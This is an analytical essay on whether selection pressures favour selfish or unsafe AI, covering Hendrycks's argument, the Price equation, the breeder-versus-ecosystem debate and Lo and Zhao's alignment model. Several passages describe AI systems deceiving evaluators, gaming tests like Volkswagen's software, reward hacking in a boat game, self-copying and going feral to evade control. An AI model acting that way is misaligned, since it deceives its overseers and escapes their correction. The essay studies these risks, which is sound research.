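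Hendrycks also points to the history of AI. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that its engineers could inspect. The later program AlphaZero learned chess by playing millions of games against itself, and its methods are much harder to understand. People adopted this kind of AI because it worked better, even though it was harder to understand. The history is therefore good evidence that people will give up some safety for performance, but weaker evidence that harmful behaviour itself helps a system spread.

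### When breaking the law stops paying

An agent that could judge perfectly when to break the law would never do worse than a law-abiding one in the same situation. Suppose a fraud would earn $100,000 and has a 5 per cent chance of detection. A fine of more than $2 million would make it unprofitable on average, even if the firm kept the money. If the chance of detection were 50 per cent, a fine of more than $200,000 would be enough. But an agent with perfect judgement would obey the law in these cases and break it only when that was profitable. Fines and better detection can therefore at most eliminate its advantage.

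Real agents make mistakes, which can reverse the advantage. Suppose the fine for a fraud is $2 million, and the agent estimates the chance of detection at 2 per cent when it is really 10 per cent. The agent expects each fraud to cost $40,000 in fines on average, but the true average is $200,000, so a fraud that brings in $100,000 loses $100,000 on average.

Having fewer constraints can also become a disadvantage if it drives customers away. A bank that needs an agent to move its clients' money has good reason to pay more for one that will not steal under any circumstances. A less constrained agent is worth less to the bank because its extra options include stealing. A regulator could add to this disadvantage by testing agents before sale and banning those that break the law when it appears that no one is watching.

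But customers and regulators have to be able to tell the two kinds of agent apart. Hendrycks compares the problem to Volkswagen's cars, whose software reduced emissions during official tests and allowed more pollution on the road. Harsher penalties may not help. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* presents a model in which penalties favour real compliance only if they are large enough to discourage misconduct but not so large that faking compliance or evading control becomes the better option.

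Penalties can also arrive too late. A complicated fraud case can last four years, and if developers released a new version every two months, 24 generations would pass in that time.

### Pleasing customers and deceiving them

The economist Tyler Cowen complained in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (Marginal Revolution, 2023) that Hendrycks paid too little attention to the people who choose which systems to copy. Cowen argued that, at least at first, people will copy and recommend AI that pleases them, and that few employers want ruthless assistants. He added that people can reward good work through contracts and stop investing in systems that do not deliver it. Cowen reported that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80 per cent, and asked why anyone would reach such an extreme conclusion without a formal model that included these choices.

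Others have since developed the point into an objection about domestication. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that selection for usefulness makes AI submissive or sycophantic, the opposite of selfish. The Quillette article expresses doubt that even a ruthless market would favour selfish AI, but warns, as Hendrycks does, that AI reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger.

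Hendrycks's argument that AI only has to appear useful partly answers Cowen. People reward answers they believe to be correct, so a system that knows more than its users may do better by telling them what they expect to hear.

Harris (2026) formalizes this idea in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*. In the model, AI systems design their successors, and people decide how much computing power to give each one. If the resources a system gains from real ability and from deceiving its evaluators add together, evolution selects for both ability and deception. Cowen is therefore right that human preferences influence which systems spread, but people can act only on what they can observe.

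Harris suggests that people could reduce the problem by allocating resources according to objective tests instead of their own judgement. This would work for a program that has to sort a list correctly, but much less well for legal advice, where mistakes may not become apparent for years.

Competition between AI systems may also encourage deception directly. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that training systems against each other could select for dishonesty and aggression. In experiments reported in *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents that adapted under competition became more deceptive.

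### The Price equation and a worked example

Hendrycks justifies applying evolutionary theory to AI partly by appeal to the Price equation, which the population geneticist George Price published in 1970. It separates the effect of selection from every other cause of change in a population. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, gives it as

*w̄* Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*).

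Here *z* is any measurable trait, *z̄* is its average in the population, and Δ*z̄* is the change in that average from one generation to the next. Fitness, *w*, is the number of copies a type leaves, and *w̄* is average fitness. The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is positive if types with more of the trait leave more copies, negative if they leave fewer, and zero if there is no such association. The last term is the average difference in the trait between copies and their originals, weighted by the number of copies each original leaves.

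In words, the average changes for two reasons: some types leave more copies than others, and copies can differ from their originals.

Suppose 10 per cent of agents lack the rule against breaking the law, and people copy them at 1.1 times the rate of the rest. Let *z* be 1 for an agent without the rule and 0 for an agent with it, so that *z̄* is the share without it. Average fitness is

0.1 × 1.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.01.

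With only two types, the covariance is the product of their shares and the difference in their fitness:

0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009.

If every copy is faithful, the last term is zero and the share rises by 0.009 ÷ 1.01, or about 0.0089. Agents without the rule therefore make up 10.9 per cent of the population after one generation. Repeating the calculation gives 49.9 per cent after 23 generations and a majority, 52.3 per cent, after 24.

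If they have no advantage, the covariance is zero and their share stays at 10 per cent, apart from random variation. If fines and lost customers lead people to copy them at only 0.9 times the rate of the rest, their share falls to 9.1 per cent after one generation and 0.9 per cent after 24.

The last term can matter more than selection. If developers restored the missing rule in about 8 per cent of the copies made from agents without it, the share of agents without the rule would stay at 10 per cent in the next generation. Restoring it in more than 9.1 per cent every generation would eventually eliminate these agents, despite their advantage.

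Change in the other direction could have just as large an effect. If routine retraining accidentally removed the rule from 5 per cent of the copies of law-abiding agents, that would add 0.045 to the right-hand side of the equation, five times the contribution of selection. The accidental loss of safeguards during harmless fine-tuning is a change of this kind, and the shared trends that Laufer and colleagues found among models on Hugging Face may be too.

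When AI systems design their own successors, generations could differ greatly. Harris shows that average fitness might then fall, because a successful system could design unsuccessful ones. Fitness is sure to approach the highest attainable level only under extra assumptions, including that fitness has an upper limit and that every system has at least some minimum chance of producing a copy of itself that goes on producing identical copies.

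Frank reports that some biologists dismiss the Price equation as a tautology. He agrees that it is true by definition but defends it as a way of separating selection from other causes. Because it is true by definition, the equation cannot show whether unsafe AI will outcompete safe AI. It also covers only one generation at a time, so the figure of 24 generations assumes that the advantage never changes.

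### Why human altruism may not carry over to AI

Natural selection can produce altruism as well as ruthless behaviour. Vampire bats share blood with companions that have failed to feed, and people often help strangers. Hendrycks considers the main mechanisms proposed to explain such altruism and argues that most of them would not protect people from AI.

Reciprocity is one explanation for why animals and people help others, who may return the favour or think better of them for it. It could also lead AI systems to help people while those systems still need them. Hendrycks thinks that once AI is far more capable, people may have as little to offer it as ravens have to offer us.

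Another explanation is kinship. Under a rule named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, a gene for helping relatives can spread if the benefit to the relative, multiplied by how closely related the two animals are, exceeds the helper's loss. AI systems may share code and weights with each other, but they share almost nothing comparable with people, so kin selection would favour AI that helps other AI. Selection between groups can also reward cooperation within a group, but chimpanzees that cooperate with their own troop are vicious towards others, and a group made up only of AI systems might outcompete one that includes people.

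Hendrycks also doubts that greater intelligence will make AI moral. That would happen only if reason could discover moral truths, those truths were good for people, and AI acted on them. An AI that set out to maximise happiness might replace people with digital minds that needed fewer resources to be happy.

Reciprocity may last longer than Hendrycks suggests. AI systems currently depend on people for chips, electricity and repairs, and people can favour the systems that treat them well. Hendrycks also says little about kindness that persists after it stops being useful. Many people protect animals that will never repay them, because sympathy that evolved within human groups also extends to other species. AI might likewise keep a concern for people that it acquired in training. Strong selection would eventually remove that concern, but nobody knows how long this would take.

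### Hendrycks's remedies

Hendrycks proposes several remedies but expects none of them to be enough alone. The first is better training objectives, because AI often exploits badly chosen ones. In one boat-racing game, an AI earned more points by circling the same three targets than by finishing the course, even as it crashed and caught fire. To avoid relying on a single moral theory, he suggests a simulated "parliament" in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely people think it is to be true.

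He also proposes an artificial conscience, which would be a separate part of the system that blocks harmful actions, and tools that inspect an AI's internal workings for signs of deception. Making AI report its beliefs honestly would help less if those beliefs were wrong, because an AI that mistakenly believed a dangerous plan was safe could describe it as safe without lying.

Hendrycks's other proposals concern institutions. AI systems could band together against any one that tried to dominate the rest, though they might then collude against people. Governments could regulate AI as strictly as aviation and agree on treaties to limit military competition. He also advises against giving AI rights for the next several decades, since rights would limit people's influence over which systems spread.

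An artificial conscience is vulnerable to Hendrycks's own argument because it limits an AI system's options. If having more options brings success, a company that installs a conscience will lose ground to one that does not. This is why he claims that making some AI safe is not enough. A remedy has to apply to every serious competitor or make safe systems more successful than unsafe ones. He therefore urges companies and countries to cooperate to end the competitive pressure.

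The claim is too strong for markets where customers can insist on safety. A hospital that buys only from approved suppliers can keep a safe system on the market even if an unscrupulous one makes more money in finance. The claim is more convincing for war, where rivals can take territory and resources by force. Hendrycks imagines leaders who believe that autonomous weapons carry a 10 per cent risk of losing control but that refusing to use them would mean certain defeat, and such leaders might well accept the risk.

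### Earlier versions of the argument

The question predates modern AI. In 1863 the writer Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on us. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* starts from that idea. It also cites a 1991 conceptual essay in which Farmer and Belin argued that self-reproducing artificial life could evolve beyond human control, and urged people to start shaping its evolution early.

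Bostrom (2004) worked out much of Hendrycks's argument earlier, in *The Future of Human Evolution*. He imagines a future in which people can upload their minds to computers and copy themselves. To save effort, some of them hire software modules to do their arithmetic, then their writing, and eventually to make decisions about their lives. Those who prefer to do these things themselves, like people who knit their own cardigans, gradually lose out to more efficient competitors. The result could be a rich and technologically advanced society with no conscious beings left to enjoy it. In a second scenario, the workers remain conscious, but competition leaves them time only for dull work.

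Bostrom was challenging the assumption that evolution will continue to lead somewhere good, not predicting either outcome. He was less concerned than Hendrycks with crime and deception, and more concerned with the loss of everything worthwhile that does not help anyone compete, such as friendship, music and play.

Bostrom also distinguishes two meanings of "outcompeted". A group may die out, or it may survive and even grow while its share of the population shrinks. In the worked example, if the number of law-abiding agents grew by 5 per cent per generation, it would more than triple in 24 generations, although they would by then be a minority. Bostrom would still regard a shrinking share as a disaster if the others used up resources that could have supported more worthwhile lives.

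Bostrom thinks that preventing harmful types from appearing would not be enough, because some people would already choose efficiency over everything else, and even a small minority of them could multiply until they dominated. Society would have to change which types succeed, for example by taxing the outsourcing of mental work and subsidising minds that keep their capacity for enjoyment. Bostrom doubts that a free market would protect such minds. More efficient competitors might rob them, their own values might change over time, and each person might leave it to others to pay for their preservation.

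A country that adopted these policies alone would become less productive and fall behind its rivals. Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making power at the top, could control evolution in the long run. A singleton could be a democratic world government or even a shared moral code strong enough to enforce itself.

Coordination short of a singleton might be enough for commercial AI. If a large market admitted only AI that had passed strict tests, foreign developers would have a reason to meet its standard, as carmakers do when they export to countries with strict safety rules. But market access gives little incentive to a government building AI for its own army, so Bostrom's case for global coordination is much harder to reject for military AI.

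## The dispute over whether AI systems are bred or evolve on their own

Hendrycks predicts that competition will make AI selfish, based on what natural selection has done to animals. Boudry and Friederich (2024), in *The Selfish Machine?*, argue that AI development is more like dog breeding than evolution in the wild. Most dogs are gentle with people because people decided which ones could breed. Two biologists and an AI researcher replied in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in 2026 that open-weight models already weaken the comparison because so many people can copy and change the models.

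### What the comparison with dogs shows

The two philosophers accept that AI development can meet the three conditions for natural selection, but point out that dog breeding does too. The conditions don't specify who or what determines which individuals reproduce, and the result depends heavily on this. In the wild, a trait that helps an animal survive and seize resources usually spreads. But breeders often kill dogs that attack people, or stop them from mating, so aggressive dogs have fewer descendants.

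Hendrycks treated the difference between natural and artificial selection as having little theoretical importance. Boudry and Friederich agree that selection occurs in either case, but say the difference determines what selection produces. In their view, Hendrycks shows that AI undergoes selection in a broad sense that includes breeding, but then predicts selfishness, which they expect only from undirected selection.

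They judge how domesticated a species is by how much humans control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. Animals that escape human control altogether "go feral", and natural selection takes over again. AI systems are still domesticated by this test, because people decide which ones to develop and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself and competing with other models.

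A domesticated system can still be dangerous. Some breeders deliberately bred vicious dogs, and an army could likewise select AI systems for how well they kill. How reassuring the comparison is therefore depends on what the breeders want.

### Darwinian spaces

Boudry and Friederich think AI development differs from typical natural selection in other ways. They use an idea from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space". Each dimension of the space measures one feature of the population, such as how faithfully offspring copy their parents, how far success depends on an individual's own traits rather than luck, or how smoothly fitness changes as traits change. A population that scores highly on most dimensions is a clear case of Darwinian evolution. Empires are a marginal case because they can grow at different rates but do not clearly reproduce.

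AI development is very different from clear cases of evolution in several ways. Animals inherit their traits from one or two parents, while AI systems can include ideas from competitors and older products, especially when companies publish their work. Engineers can also redesign a system from scratch, which evolution cannot do. For Boudry and Friederich, the most important difference is that engineers have some idea of what a change will do and choose deliberately among the results.

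These differences make AI less like wildlife, but some of them could make harmful traits spread faster. Bacteria can become resistant to antibiotics by copying genes from quite different bacteria. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, the PNAS paper suggests that a language model could similarly work out what it needed to survive, then find and add the code.

### Whether markets breed for safety

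Competition might push a company to abandon its good intentions, and Boudry and Friederich concede that markets can produce outcomes nobody intended. But they argue that competition has made some dangerous technologies safer. Airlines compete under strict regulation for passengers who want to fly safely, and flying has become much safer. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements that followed contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although early critics expected competition to erode its standards.

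Aviation is a favourable example for the claim that markets reward safety, because a crash kills the airline's own customers and makes the news. An AI sales assistant that misleads shoppers may do its owner no harm unless someone notices. The history of aviation is therefore better evidence that markets will produce AI that serves its buyers than that they will produce AI that is honest with everyone else.

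Boudry and Friederich also consider the objection that a selfish AI could work out what its developers were selecting for and pretend to be docile. They find this close to circular, since the AI would have to be selfish already. For selfishness to evolve gradually, developers would have to miss it, or fail to select against it, over many generations. This fairly answers the case of an AI that plans its deception, but it does not cover a system that misleads people by accident and spreads because they cannot tell. In Harris's model, the systems count as domesticated because people allocate their computing power, yet selection can still favour deception.

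Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could become a grave danger if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing power and money. They add that very capable systems would probably plan their own evolution rather than leave it to blind selection, but such plans would not necessarily be good for people.

### The warning from evolutionary biology

Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry published the PNAS paper in April 2026. Müller studies the evolution of viruses, Steels is an AI researcher, and Szathmáry is known for his work on the major transitions in evolution, such as the origin of multicellular life. Their abstract, which The Living Library reproduces, defines "evolvable AI" as AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. They think it may emerge soon and could be dangerous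 without being very intelligent. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which is extremely simple but manipulates the mammals it infects.

Their paper introduced the distinction between breeder scenarios, in which people control reproduction, and ecosystem scenarios, in which nobody does. Tierra, an early experiment in artificial life, is a contained example of an ecosystem. Small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, and nobody gives them a task. Boudry recounts in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that such experiments produced parasites, parasites that live off other parasites, and deception.

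The PNAS paper and Boudry disagree about a more recent system, the Darwin Gödel Machine. It picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests that version on programming problems. The process also improves the agents' ability to modify themselves. The paper treats this as a step towards an ecosystem, but Boudry classes it as breeding because people chose the tests that largely decide which agents have successors. He seems right about the present system. The classification would change if the agents could find their own computing power and keep running regardless of their scores.

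The scientists object to the comparison with dogs mainly because breeders selected animals for traits such as milk yield or fur colour, which had no effect on whether people could control them. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, the advantage that lets people control other species. Boudry replies that developers have improved chess programs for decades, and the programs now far surpass any grandmaster but are no harder to control. The example shows that ability in one field need not produce a drive to dominate. But a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent that can write software and break into networks has skills that would help it evade control if it ever acted against its operators.

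A further argument is that any imperfect attempt to control evolving AI would favour the variants best able to get around it, just as antibiotics leave resistant bacteria to reproduce. Something similar could happen under breeding. If a company discards every model that fails a test for deception, it keeps the honest models and any deceptive ones the test missed.

The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says the scientists therefore want central human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete". Taken literally, that would rule out publishing a model's weights.

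### Open weights and many breeders

The PNAS paper criticises Boudry and Friederich for assuming central control. Once weights are public, they are easy to copy and modify, and users, hobbyists and competitors all affect which versions spread. In a passage Boudry quotes, the scientists write that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology".

They add that selection continues after the original developer has finished. A company may select for docility, but a social media platform may then favour versions that hold people's attention, and criminals may favour versions good at attacking computers. These later choices can bring back traits the company removed.

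Boudry replied in May 2026 in Quillette and in his longer essay, then published a condensed version as a letter in PNAS in July. He argues that selection by many uncoordinated people is still breeding. Medieval farmers and dog owners had no central programme and made many of their choices unconsciously, yet they produced domesticated crops and dogs. Because breeders wanted different things, they bred dogs in many different directions. A variety of aims should likewise make AI less likely to converge on one selfish, power-seeking type.

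Boudry accepts that criminals and attention-seeking platforms may breed harmful AI. He compares such AI to cigarettes, which tobacco companies designed to be as addictive as possible. In both cases the harm comes from people pursuing profit or other aims, and he sees no need to explain it by blind evolution.

Variety makes a single dangerous type less likely if breeders' preferences differ. But some preferences are nearly universal, such as buyers' preference for low prices and answers that look right. People who modify models on Hugging Face also tend to change them in similar ways. Those changes involved things like language and documentation, not selfishness, but they show that many independent choices can push in the same direction. Variety also offers little protection against a rare disaster, because one lineage bred for attacks could cause it.

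### The comparison with computer viruses

Boudry thinks some AI systems will probably go feral eventually, by accident or because someone releases them on purpose. He accepts that they would be very hard to eradicate, for the reason the biologists give, but he doubts that this would be the end of the world. His main evidence is that computer viruses and worms have spread on their own since the 1980s, with billions of machines to attack, and have not brought down the internet. Attackers gain a temporary advantage, defenders update their software, and neither side wins for good. He expects well-behaved AI to help hunt down the feral kind.

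His paper with Friederich lists most computer viruses as a marginal case of Darwinian evolution because they reproduce without any source of variation. Some viruses alter their own code to avoid detection, but most improvements come from human programmers. This weakens the comparison, because forty years of viruses provide fairly little evidence about software that could improve by itself over many generations.

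Feral AI would also have disadvantages that computer viruses lack. A virus can be a tiny file, but a capable model needs expensive hardware, and every computer has an owner who wants it for something else. One of Boudry's readers argued that an AI trying to improve itself would have to steal so much computing power that it could hardly stay hidden. These are good reasons to expect the largest models to struggle to survive on their own, but they apply less to small models or to a system that can earn money and rent computers.

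Another reader pointed out that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because their ancestors were bred to live with us. An AI that escaped might similarly keep the docility it learned in training. The experiment with ships and trade routes suggests this docility could be fragile, since a little contrary training overrode most of what the model had learned. But that training was deliberate, and a feral system would have to change in some other way.

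### Precaution, testing and deception

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer Boudry's letter in *Reply to Boudry*, which PNAS published on 2 July. They appeal first to the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They want policy to address the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion, since some experts think AI could cause society to collapse.

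Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, objects that the principle leaves out what people lose by doing without a technology. He blames it for opposition to nuclear power, which prolonged the use of deadlier fossil fuels, and for delays to Golden Rice, a crop engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency. He allows that catastrophic and irreversible risks may deserve special treatment, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, so the two sides agree on the most extreme case. The principle matters more for measures with larger drawbacks, such as restricting open weights, which would also cut off much independent research.

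Müller and colleagues also argue that breeding itself can go wrong, because people can judge complex AI only by its outward behaviour and may miss rare, catastrophic failures. Boudry replies that all breeders had the same limitation until recently, since they chose dogs by looks and behaviour for millennia without knowing any genetics.

But a breeder's mistake affects one litter at a time, while a company may run the same model for millions of people. Suppose a model fails dangerously once in a million tasks. A company that tests it on 10,000 tasks has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing a failure, but if customers then give it 10 million tasks a day, it will fail about ten times daily. Breeders' long success with animals is therefore weak evidence that testing a model's outward behaviour is enough.

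The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues say that deception, whether it evolved or came from training, gives AI systems leverage over people, which could help the systems reproduce. In tests, AI systems have already copied themselves without human help. Evolution did not produce this ability, but Müller and colleagues think it makes a move to the ecosystem scenario possible.

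Boudry says language models only appear to deceive. A moth's false eyespots are deceptive in the biological sense because they help the moth's genes spread. He says that whether a deployed model is copied in future doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone, and that companies retrain models they catch misleading people. This is convincing for deception that companies detect. But if a firm renews its contract for a chatbot because the chatbot's false reports made it look successful, deception has helped the chatbot spread, which counts as biological deception by Boudry's own standard.

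### Measuring whether a system can evolve

A second letter in PNAS, published on 10 July, tries to make the argument useful to regulators. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, accept the distinction between breeders and ecosystems but say that officials need a repeatable way to tell when a system is moving from one to the other. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that covers five properties:

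- whether the system can copy itself or start new instances
- whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist in later versions
- whether it has ways to vary, such as rewriting or fine-tuning itself
- whether something selects among the variants, such as test scores, sales or success at evading controls
- whether it can act on its surroundings, for example through a web browser, cloud servers or robots

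A company's customer-service model might have most of the five properties but be unable to copy itself. An agent that could also rent servers and start new versions of itself on them would have all five. The two would be assessed very differently even if they used the same underlying model, which gives this assessment an advantage over tests that measure only what a model can do.

Rana and Singh would require developers of high-impact agents to keep records of each system's ancestry, and would forbid agents to acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision. Each variant would carry a digital signature that its developer could revoke. These rules suit a company that runs its own agents, but they would be hard to apply to open weights, because anyone who modifies a downloaded model can ignore the signature and keep no records. Rana and Singh also give no figures for how much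 of each property is too much, so regulators would have to set the thresholds.

### Traits that nobody chose

The dispute is mainly about whether many people making separate choices can produce traits that none of them wanted. Boudry is right that a person or company still makes most decisions to copy an AI system. But someone choosing a low price or a fast answer may also get traits they didn't choose. Boudry and Friederich's own paper mentions potato breeders who controlled their plants' reproduction and still produced poisonous new varieties without selecting for poison.

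Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, produced a similar effect with AI agents. Each simulated market contained 20 agents that used the same Claude model and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a task. In each of 25 rounds, the agents solved an arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with one that used a rewritten prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. The model that rewrote the prompts received no information about the market.

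In one version of the market, agents started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong, but paid 1 unit for every token they wrote. An agent that used the starting average of 309 tokens lost about 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth. By the last round, average use had fallen to 160 tokens and accuracy from 37 to 10 per cent. The surviving prompts contained instructions such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Do not write a single word". Agents that wrote less made more mistakes because the model is better at arithmetic when it works through the steps.

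Nobody had rewarded wrong answers, and the agents could not have planned to cheat, because they did not know the payment rule and had no memory. When the researchers instead replaced agents at random, accuracy rose from 38 to 67 per cent, though with ten runs the rise could have been chance. Careless rewriting therefore does not explain the collapse. In another market, which fined agents for mistakes and did not charge for tokens, accuracy reached 94 per cent. The researchers did not test a market with both fines and a token charge.

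The experiment is also relevant to Boudry's argument that variety prevents convergence. In eight of the ten runs with a charge for tokens, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder. This shows how quickly a shared cost can eliminate variety, but the market had only one source of pressure, so the result is weak evidence about markets where buyers have different tastes.

Boudry could fairly reply that Pilgrim and colleagues designed the payment rule, and that real customers would soon abandon a calculator that was wrong nine times out of ten. They also chose a task where they already knew brevity harms accuracy. The result is most relevant where buyers can see what an answer costs but cannot easily check whether it is right, as with much legal or financial advice.

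People can therefore control which AI systems are copied without controlling which traits spread. This supports part of the selection argument, since unsafe traits can become common without any AI system going feral. It does not show that they usually will, since agents became accurate under a different payment rule. Boudry's distinction still matters for policy, because governments can use fines, liability and safety tests to change which systems people copy as long as people make that choice, but a system that copies itself on stolen computers has no owner to fine.

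## Lo and Zhao's model of when selection favours alignment

If people decide which AI systems get copied, they can favour the ones that help them. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, by the MIT economist Andrew Lo and his colleague Chaoyi Zhao (November 2026), calculates how accurately people would have to identify helpful systems for those systems to survive competition. Hendrycks used the Price equation, which holds whichever kind of system has the advantage. Lo and Zhao instead derive the advantage from what an AI system gives up to help people and what people give it in return.

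### How the model works

Each lineage consists of many copies that share weights and infrastructure. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting three months to a year. In each generation, a self-directed copy puts everything it earns into making more copies. An aligned copy spends a fraction *c* of its earnings on a service to people, such as public-health work, and reinvests the rest. "Aligned" here means useful to people in general rather than obedient to an operator. Lineages differ in the share of their copies that are aligned and pass this share on to the next generation.

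Each generation also has a probability *p* of a shock that hits every copy at once, such as a flaw in the shared weights, a power failure or a coordinated shutdown. Anthropic's worldwide withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 was similar, since it stopped all the copies together. After a shock, a copy has successors only if somebody restores it. People restore an aligned copy with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*. At *s* = 1 they restore only aligned copies, and at *s* = 1/2 they are equally likely to restore either kind. They can also reward copies in normal times, with the same accuracy *s*.

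The table shows the average number of successors for each kind of copy. A self-directed copy can pay for *m* successors in a normal generation, and a reward increases that number by a fraction *B*. *H* is the number of successors people provide when they help a copy after a shock, and *h* is any capacity a lineage has to restore its own copies, as a fraction of *H*.

| Kind of copy | After a shock | In a normal generation |
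|---|---|---|
| Aligned | *H*(*s* + *h*) | *m*(1 − *c* + *sB*) |
| Self-directed | *H*(1 − *s* + *h*) | *m*(1 + (1 − *s*)*B*) |

### Why a mixture can grow fastest

*Alignment by Socialization*, a companion paper, has a simpler example of the main idea. Suppose that in 80 per cent of generations only copies that complete their task have successors, and in the other 20 per cent only copies that follow a rule of conduct do. A copy that always completes the task has an 80 per cent chance of having successors. But if every copy always completes the task, the lineage dies out in the first generation that requires following the rule. In the long run, the lineage grows fastest if 80 per cent of its copies complete the task and 20 per cent follow the rule, even though the average copy then has only a 68 per cent chance of having successors.

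In Lo and Zhao's model, alignment is a form of insurance, as spreading money across different assets is for an investor. It slows a lineage's growth in normal times but brings it more help after a shock. The AI systems do not need to understand or plan this, because lineages with a better mixture end up with more copies.

### Theorem 1

Let *r* = 2*s* − 1. This is the difference between an aligned copy's chance of getting help and a self-directed copy's chance, so it is 0 when people help indiscriminately and 1 when they never make a mistake. Theorem 1 gives the aligned share *f* that makes a lineage grow fastest in the long run, provided people restore at least some copies:

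- If *s* = 1/2, then *f* = 0.
- If *s* > 1/2 and *rB* ≥ *c*, then *f* = 1.
- If *s* > 1/2 and *rB* < *c*, then

*f* = *p*(1 + (1 − *s*)*B*)/(*c* − *rB*) − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/*r* − (1 − *p*)*h*/*r*,

where a result below 0 counts as 0 and a result above 1 counts as 1.

When people help aligned and self-directed AI systems equally, alignment puts a system at a disadvantage that nothing offsets. Aligned systems might make people richer and better able to maintain AI, but their self-directed competitors would benefit just as much without that disadvantage.

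Selection favours full alignment if the extra reward an aligned copy can expect, *rB*, is at least as large as what it loses by serving people. Aligned copies then do at least as well as self-directed ones in normal times and better after a shock. The condition resembles Hamilton's rule for helping relatives, with the accuracy of people's help in place of kinship.

When rewards do not make up for what a lineage loses by being aligned, the formula has three terms. Lo and Zhao call the first the hedge, which is the value of alignment as insurance. It grows as shocks become more frequent or as that loss shrinks. The second is leakage, which accounts for help that goes to self-directed copies by mistake. The third is substitution, since a lineage that can restore itself has less need to earn human help.

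### A worked example

Suppose shocks have a probability of 2 per cent per generation and serving people costs 10 per cent of a copy's earnings. People give no rewards, make no mistakes, and are the only source of restoration. Apart from a constant, the long-run growth rate is then

*p* log *f* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *cf*).

This is highest when *f* = *p*/*c*, or 20 per cent. A fully self-directed lineage would disappear at the first shock. A fully aligned one would survive but lose 10 per cent of its potential growth in every normal generation, compared with 2 per cent for the mixed lineage. Averaged over many generations, the mixed lineage grows about 5 per cent faster per generation than the fully aligned one, even though shocks hurt it more.

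If accuracy falls to 90 per cent, *r* is 0.8 and leakage is 0.98 × 0.1/0.8 = 0.1225. That leaves an aligned share of 0.2 − 0.1225 = 0.0775, or about 8 per cent. The next table shows how other changes affect the result.

| Accuracy *s* | Self-restoration *h* | Reward *B* | Aligned share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| 0.855 or less | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0% |
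| 0.9 | 0 | 0.05 | 21% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.125 | 100% |

Without rewards, people can choose quite accurately and still get no alignment. At 90 per cent accuracy, the aligned share of a lineage falls to zero once its capacity to restore itself reaches about 6 per cent of the human capacity for restoration. Even perfectly accurate choices fail once that figure reaches about 20 per cent.

Rewards have a much stronger effect because people can give them in every normal generation, while shocks come only once in 50 generations on average. With these numbers, the formula gives 100 per cent alignment at a reward of about 0.103. At 0.125, the expected reward alone covers the cost of alignment, so full alignment would win however rare shocks were.

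This weakens the selection argument's fourth step, that safety lowers the return on an AI system. Lo and Zhao accept that helping people has a downside for an AI system, but they show that selection can still favour it if people direct enough help or money to the right systems.

### How the advantage can disappear

A lineage can become less dependent on people by putting resources into backups and repairs. In the example with 90 per cent accuracy, serving people provides restoration at a rate of *r*/*c*, or 8 times *H*, per unit of yield. If technology improves until self-repair provides restoration at a higher rate, selection switches abruptly from favouring some alignment to favouring none.

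Growth in the AI population can have the same effect without any new technology. If people can restore only a fixed number of copies, each copy's expected help shrinks as the population grows. If self-restoration starts at 1 per cent of the human help available per copy, a little over a sixfold increase in the AI population would eliminate alignment at 90 per cent accuracy. The loss is permanent if AI can keep growing without human help.

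People may also stop choosing carefully. Testing AI systems takes effort, and people who leave it to others may still benefit from the alignment it produces. In Lo and Zhao's model, people inherit carefulness. If careful people get no private benefit from it, they have fewer descendants than careless people, and the trait disappears. If they get some private benefit, the trait can survive, but only when enough people are already careful.

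In the worked example, if careful people choose with 90 per cent accuracy and everyone else helps at random, about 89 per cent of people would have to be careful before selection favoured any alignment. The free-rider problem is plausible, but its evolutionary form is not very realistic, because companies and governments do most of the choosing and can change their policies much more often than once a human generation. A government could also pay for testing with taxes, so that nobody avoids the cost.

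Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, asks whether AI systems could do the choosing instead. In this model, AI farmers grow hops or barley, trade to make beer, and decide how much to send to people and how much to spend on new farms. People have no control after the start. In simulations where a language model made the farmers' decisions, farmers with a simple rule to share soon lost out to selfish ones. Farmers that refused to trade with selfish partners kept sharing for longer, but eventually collapsed too.

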